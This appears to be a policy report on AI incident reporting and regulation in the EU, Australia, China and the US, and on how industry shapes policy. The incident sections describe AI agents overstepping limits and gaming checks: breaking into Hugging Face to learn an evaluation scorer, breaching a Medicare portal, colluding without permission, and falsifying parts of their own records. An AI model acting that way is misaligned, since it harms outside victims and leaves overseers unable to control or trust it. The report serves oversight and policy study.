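Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have extra duties if a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold for audits in Illinois. These developers must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. Releasing the weights openly does not free a developer from these duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

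The law leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French lab Mistral have signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires a developer to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. It also sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

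| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, basic rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the European rule, a lab that learned on 1 March that someone had copied its weights would have until 6 March to report it. Unlike CISA's planned 72-hour rule, the European rule applies to a developer because of the model it makes, even if the developer doesn't run critical infrastructure.

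The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. If a developer's safeguards are inadequate, the fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

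The Commission used the first of these powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests, which news reports often combine. In one set, the Commission asked developers about outside evaluations, the monitoring of models after release, and security, including how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them. The Commission was still reviewing the replies that month.

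The Commission can fine a developer for a false or incomplete answer, which makes a request harder to ignore than a letter from CAISI. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can then test the model. A request does not mean that the developer has broken the law.

The EU has been weakest at testing. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos Preview without obtaining access, while UK AISI had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to another model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had not decided which of its offices should receive it. Britain got further without legal power, probably because its specialists' findings were useful to the labs.

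The Commission's position is stronger now that it can order an evaluation, but it still needs skilled testers and a place to keep an unreleased model safe from theft. It is building its own secure test environments and is in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. A panel of 60 scientists advises it. The law may also have a gap, because its duties apply to developers that put models on the European market. If a lab in California keeps a model for its own use, the Commission may struggle to claim authority over that model, even if one of its agents attacks a European company.

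AI labs still contact regulators informally, even where regulators have legal power over them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their agents' break-ins before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet fine them, although they knew it would be able to within days.

### Australia

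Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and gave it A$29.9 million. The institute tests models, tracks new risks and tells regulators where their rules have gaps. It cannot require a lab to take part. The government had earlier considered compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI, but in December 2025 it chose to rely on existing laws. In 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum with the government, agreeing to share findings with the institute and take part in joint evaluations.

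The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) combines the roles of the NSA and much of CISA, so one agency both gathers foreign intelligence and warns companies about attacks. Its best-known ties are with companies that host AI models as well as other software. Since 2023 it has had a programme with Microsoft to exchange threat information, and in 2024 the government hired Amazon to build a cloud for top secret data. Through these arrangements ASD can learn a lot about two large hosts, but not what a lab in San Francisco is testing.

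Australian law deals more directly than American law with companies' fear of reporting. Under rules passed in 2024, officials generally may not use what a company tells ASD about a cyber incident to penalise the company for breaking civil rules. Regulators can still investigate and obtain the same facts elsewhere, so a company that asks for help does not escape responsibility. Congress could borrow this rule for the reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force is designing. Australia's parliament also created a board to study major incidents without assigning blame, much as the ROOT CAUSE Act would in the United States.

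Infrastructure operators must report the most serious incidents affecting their own systems within 12 hours. After an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, the portal's operator could report only what it had noticed, while OpenAI held the agent's records. Anyone drafting new rules after the parliamentary inquiry into OpenAI would have to decide whether the developer should report as well, and how to enforce that duty against a company whose staff and computers are mostly abroad.

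### China

Since September 2021, companies that make software or network equipment in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. They must also fix the flaws and tell their customers. Researchers who find flaws in other people's products are encouraged to report them to the ministry but do not have to. Anyone who wants to make a flaw public before a fix is ready must first consult the authorities.

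The rule also forbids giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese lab whose model found the PHP flaws could therefore have told PHP's maintainers, but not Gold Eagle or a security firm in the United States.

In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found the Log4j flaw and told the software's American maintainers, as researchers in most countries would have done. The ministry said the company had not reported the flaw promptly to the state, and suspended it for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information.

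The ministry can use early reports to protect Chinese networks. But companies can seldom write and distribute a fix within 48 hours, so the state often learns of a flaw while every user is still exposed. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry's system passed reports to other bodies, including one linked to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. They could not establish how often hackers had used a flaw reported in this way. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations, after a review by several departments, but no US law requires companies to supply the agencies with flaws.

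China's other AI controls at first dealt mainly with content. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must assess it and register it with the internet regulator, which looks closely at political material. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. A break-in by an AI agent could fall under the reporting rules, although their drafters had ordinary attacks in mind.

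Industry and the state also work together through associations. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close ties to the ministry. Universities, companies and state research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign AI institutes. Participation is formally voluntary, but a company that needs state approval to offer its service has a strong reason to join. Beijing has recently proposed export controls on AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

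### Shared guidance and a network of institutes

The closest international cooperation on AI security is among countries that already share intelligence. In May 2026 six cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents. They advised organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, give an agent only the access it needs and keep people in control of important actions. A bank that operates in all five countries gets one set of advice instead of five. The guidance is voluntary and written for organisations that use agents, so it would not have stopped a lab from giving an agent too much freedom in a test.

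The AI institutes have their own network, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Britain coordinates it, and the other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

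The network's members have run joint tests to see whether they would get the same results from the same model. In 2025 they tested agents for fraud, leaks of private data and hacking skill, in several languages. They found that technical choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets, could change its score. Such joint testing is needed before one country can rely on another's tests. The network, which does not include China, has no power to obtain models and is not an emergency service.

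### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as a theoretical concern and turned the discussion to US export controls. The two countries nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

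The new talks grew out of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

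Neither statement explains what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The channel might carry several messages a year under Triolo's version but could go unused for years under Chan's, in which case officials would first use it in a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before then.

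Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the meeting include that promise, so either side could easily reinterpret it.

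According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the trip that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri similarly argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. UDN reported that officials had set the dialogue's next session for 27 November, but there seems to be no public account of its results.

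Rivalry limits what the United States and China can share through the channel. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. A useful warning might also have to describe how an attack worked. American officials would hesitate to send that to a government that collects unfixed flaws, and Chinese officials could have the same worry about the NSA. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

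He also points out that each government first needs a system that makes its own AI companies report serious incidents. China already requires reports of flaws and cyber incidents, though its rules do not fit every failure of an AI agent. In the US, the Super Intelligence Force is considering whether to require reports from labs. For now, an American official could warn Beijing about a runaway agent only if the lab had chosen to tell the government, or if the victim had noticed the attack and traced it.

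## Who told whom in the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026 Hugging Face told the public that AI agents had attacked it, four days before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. OpenAI also found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it only when the company sent an email. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Outsiders can reconstruct the first two cases almost day by day, but much less of what happened in these tests.

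### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What happened | Who found out |
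|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanges unauthorised messages with other agents and reaches the internet | One OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects suspicious activity. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test can continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal server. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, and shuts it down | OpenAI's incident team |
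| 6–7 July | OpenAI reports a flaw the agents had used, then resumes its hacking tests | JFrog, which makes the server's software |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice, having also told law enforcement | The public, including OpenAI |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | Neither company makes the connection |
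| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | The two companies compare notes on stolen login details | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | The public |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. OpenAI (2026) later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, whose members can use OpenAI's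 models for this kind of work.

The companies connected their investigations partly by luck. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins because its attacker had taken them. During its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had that name by 17 July, when the companies first spoke, they could have found the link three days sooner by comparing technical traces.

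Two people gave Reuters a different account, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. They said OpenAI realised on 16 July that it was responsible, after Hugging Face published its notice. If they are right, OpenAI already knew it was responsible when it approached Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI's version is more detailed, and Hugging Face could easily contradict it. The date of the first contact is also uncertain. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

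### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. The on-call staff knew about the agents' message board from 27 June. But the leaders who handled the July server problem did not know about it or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI handled the software flaw much better than the agents' behaviour. It told JFrog about the flaw within a day, because coordinated disclosure was a familiar procedure and staff knew whom to tell. It had no equally clear procedure for agents that worked together without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety or security incidents, and that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

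OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its new response plan covers notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline.

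Critics doubt that better monitoring would have been enough. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite red flags. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Sam Altman asking for a briefing and criticising OpenAI's apparent failure to detect and stop the attack in real time.

Outside investigators could not determine what OpenAI knew and when. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at the company. They had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. But OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May and the discovery on 20 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

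OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admitted that, while editing, it had considered whether the report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omitted the prompt that researchers had given the agents.

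### Did California's law apply?

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the channel for these reports. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security, said that the Hugging Face attack had not met the threshold.

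The law lists four kinds of incident, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- The model deceived its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.
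- The model's behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR later found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. This finding, which METR published after Snow's statement, strengthens the evidence of deception but does not settle the condition about catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. They also object that, under the law, a developer is expected to know how serious an incident is before reporting it, even though officials want reports partly to learn how serious incidents are.

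OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to tell California.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service while researching public spending on medicine. The website is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

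On 23 November, a minister presented parliament with almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how the news spread. The table draws mainly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date | What happened | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal. It is already 19 June in Australia | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 55 |
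| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 16 September | ASD contacts OpenAI's Australian team | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach | 93 |
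| 24 September | News of the breach is public | 98 |

The official figure of 84 days runs from the date of the access in universal time to the date of the email in Australian time. With both dates in the same time zone, whether universal or Australian, the gap was 83 days.

Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, then waited at least 29 days to send a warning. It told ITPro that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but later said it should have shared its early findings sooner. The email it eventually sent had five paragraphs and offered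 a fuller briefing, so OpenAI could probably have sent something similar in August.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the channel. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. An outside researcher who finds a flaw would normally write to such an address, but OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent. Altman had a better opportunity to report it when he met Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, earlier in September, but Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it then. He later acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

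The government added another nine days to the delay. Services Australia spent several of them confirming the flaw, and rated the incident low impact. The AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear, although its purpose was to advise on AI risks. On 19 September an official in the minister's office asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on checking and repairing the portal.

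Officials also worried about publicity. McDonald planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Secrecy may have protected the portal from other attackers while the agency repaired it. It also gave ministers time to prepare their response.

Australia's reporting rules did not cover OpenAI, and officials advised the minister that the breach had no regulatory implications. After the breach became public, the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had committed a crime. ASD is helping with a separate forensic investigation, which depends on OpenAI for the agent's records.

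### Tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta

The third case is a set of misconfigured tests involving Anthropic, Meta, Google and the testing firm Irregular. Anthropic's dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the Anthropic tests in which its models entered outside systems |
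| May | Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| Late July or early August | Meta discloses a similar incident |
| By late September | The press has reported the Gemini case |

The evidence on Google is weak. It comes from a short item in the Ukrainian outlet bzh.life, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which calls the Gemini incident the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's tests in April make that claim doubtful.

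Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents within days of OpenAI's admission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The timing suggests that the admission prompted them either to search their records, which would mean they were slow to detect the problem, or to publish something they already knew, which would mean they had chosen to wait. The dates alone do not show which. Anthropic and OpenAI both told the European Commission before they told the public. None of these incidents triggered California's law.

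Deciding who should warn the victim is harder when a contractor is involved. The contractor may run the test and notice the problem first, while the lab holds the model's records and may expect to approve any message to outsiders. A contract could settle this by naming who must warn the victim and how soon.

METR wants labs to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones to find out what caused the model's behaviour and how its training contributed. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies.

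### Later disclosures

Some incidents became public only months later. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before, according to Mission Local.

On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. It aims to publish incidents that need no further investigation within six business days, and those that need a little within 12. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible". The Medicare breach was not among the six reports, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier.

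Publishing before a victim has fixed a flaw is risky, which is a good reason to delay. A private warning to the victim does not carry the same risk, and the victim needs it most while the flaw remains open. A firm deadline for private warnings would therefore work well alongside a flexible one for publication.

According to Stan, the Super Intelligence Force took up its first case in October, the visa applications from Anthropic's agents. The Force warned labs about late notification before it had a system for receiving their notifications.

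### What caused the delays?

| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| First warning inside OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face | About six weeks | Poor internal communication, and decisions to continue testing |
| End of that attack to OpenAI recognising its agents | 7 days | Slow detection |
| OpenAI recognising its agents to telling Hugging Face | Same day | None, if OpenAI's account is right |
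| Access to the Medicare portal to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 55 days | Slow detection |
| That record to the email | At least 29 days | Choice, with no clear duty to act sooner |
| The email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A slow channel, checks on the flaw and late escalation |
| Anthropic's first test break-in to its disclosure | At least three months | Unclear |

Slow detection caused the longest delay in the Medicare case. It is also why Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI's decisions mattered more before the Hugging Face attack, when its staff could have stopped the tests, and after 12 August, when it could have sent Australia a preliminary warning.

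An unclear duty made the second of those decisions easier. If a rule had required OpenAI to warn victims within 72 hours of discovering a breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, counting from 12 August. That is 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI found the breach, nor would it have made a difference to Hugging Face, which OpenAI says it told on the day it recognised the agents as its own.

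## How do these relationships shape policy?

Companies influence AI security policy through lobbyists and political donations, and also through the many exchanges in which officials ask them for technical information. For example, a law that gave labs 72 hours to warn victims of a breach would have to define when a lab has discovered one. To write that definition, officials would almost certainly have to ask labs how they monitor their agents, and the labs would have a stake in how the definition was written.

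| Route of influence | What officials get | What a company can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying facts | Knowledge of what unreleased models can do | A say in which dangers officials worry about |
| Advisory seats | Advice from people who run the systems | Regular contact with senior officials, and early sight of their plans |
| Staff moves | Specialists whom the government rarely trains itself | Employees who know how agencies make decisions |
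| Lobbying and political money | Arguments, suggested wording and support at elections | A hearing while a decision is still open |
| Writing standards | A text that companies have already tried out | Rules that fit what the company already does |

### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

Executive Order 14409 is the easiest case to follow, because Politico published a draft before President Trump signed a revised version.

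Anthropic supplied the facts that started the policy process. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, few people outside the company could check its claims about the model's hacking ability. On 17 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time.

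The White House then began to consider reviewing new models before their release, and its staff briefed leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to New York Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026) reports that on 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said developers should release such models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The administration soon backed away from mandatory reviews. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* notes that the Commerce Department's announcement of new CAISI testing agreements also disappeared from the department's website within days.

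Pressure also came from outside industry. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement asked him to make testing mandatory.

E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reported that industry officials began receiving details of the draft AI order on the evening of 19 May. On 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next day. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

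David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning without telling White House staff. He warned that a voluntary review might become mandatory, slow American labs and help China. Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Officials had believed that he supported the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*, an Agence France-Presse report.

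The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called Trump and persuaded him not to sign the AI executive order. Musk replied that Trump spoke to him only after deciding not to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places both conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. That timing does not show whether they came before the decision. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", while Trump said he had disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

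### How the text changed

Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order within two weeks. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not postpone a decision indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. On 1 June the three officials discussed the order at the White House, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved it that night and signed it the next day.

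| | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licences | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
| Leader of the clearinghouse | Treasury | Treasury |

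In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) calls the two texts "nearly identical". The lobbying firm BGR identified the shorter access period and the addition of the Commerce Secretary as the two notable differences.

Some companies had asked for the review period to be cut from 90 days to 14, and the final text set it at 30. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because labs could fit a 30-day review into their other preparations for a release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*. He added that lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days, not business days.

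### Did industry change the order?

The one large change went in the direction companies had requested, and it came soon after Sacks passed on industry objections. This is good evidence that people with access to Trump delayed the order and fair evidence that they helped shorten the review, but it does not show that companies chose the review's new length.

Officials were also divided. Bessent and Wiles wanted an order, while the sceptics found allies at the National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. In *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the law firm A&O Shearman interprets the 30 days as a compromise between the two camps. Such a compromise could have produced a similar number even if no company had asked for 14 days. The companies were divided too, since OpenAI supported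 the order that Sacks helped stop.

One industry source also gave Axios a practical reason to shorten the period, saying that a 90-day review might prevent a company from sharing its model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. UK AISI, which usually sees such models before release, might then have had to wait three months.

Industry did not win every point. The Treasury kept the clearinghouse despite an industry source's doubts about its expertise. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest this may reflect Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos.

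Anonymous sources may also give their allies too much credit. In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source says that Sacks secured a voluntary framework and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the clause against licensing. The May draft already contained both, so the phone call on 21 May cannot explain them, though the two men may have won those points earlier. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at BGR, thinks Sacks won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

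### The advisory board of 2024

The Biden administration gave companies a more formal way to advise it in April 2024, when the Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board with 22 members. More than half ran companies, including Sam Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. Other members included civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies, so neither Musk nor Zuckerberg had a seat.

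The board helped the department write a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure, published in November 2024. The framework set out separate responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. The board's members included lab chief executives, a civil rights lawyer and the head of an airline, so a lab executive could argue against a duty for developers, but only in front of members from other fields.

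In January 2025 the Trump administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. Companies still had access to officials, but other groups could no longer use the board to hear and answer them. The Super Intelligence Force has only two named outside advisers, one of whom is Sacks. It has promised to consult consumers and religious groups, which is a weaker commitment than giving them seats.

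### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
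- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but for now the Accord creates no legal duty. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the Accord as a step away from the government reviews that Trump ordered in June.

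Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little by signing the Accord, because both had promised 17 days earlier to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Signatories that had made no such promise probably gave up more. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, did not sign.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company can choose its own auditor and testing method, since the Accord prescribes neither. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells such assessments, so a stricter rule on who may carry them out could bring it business. Her question is still a good one, because a company could satisfy the Accord's wording with a lenient auditor and a narrow test.

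At the 3 December meeting, the companies accepted deadlines for their auditors, internal teams and minimum standards. According to CNA, they also agreed to announce by 31 December how they would stop models from entering systems unexpectedly. The companies therefore kept control of most of what these commitments contained, within dates the government set.

### Standards that later become rules

The Accord could become law the way an earlier voluntary practice did. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and in 2025 California's SB 53 required large frontier developers to do so. Legislators could draft the requirement quickly because examples already existed, but they started from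 a format the labs had designed.

Companies also help write the technical standards that spell out what laws require in practice. In Europe, a joint committee of two private standards bodies drafts standards for the AI Act, and a developer that follows officially recognised standards is generally presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half of 143 committee members came from companies or consultancies and fewer than a tenth from civil society, although the count does not show whose views prevailed in particular debates.

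### Lobbying and political money

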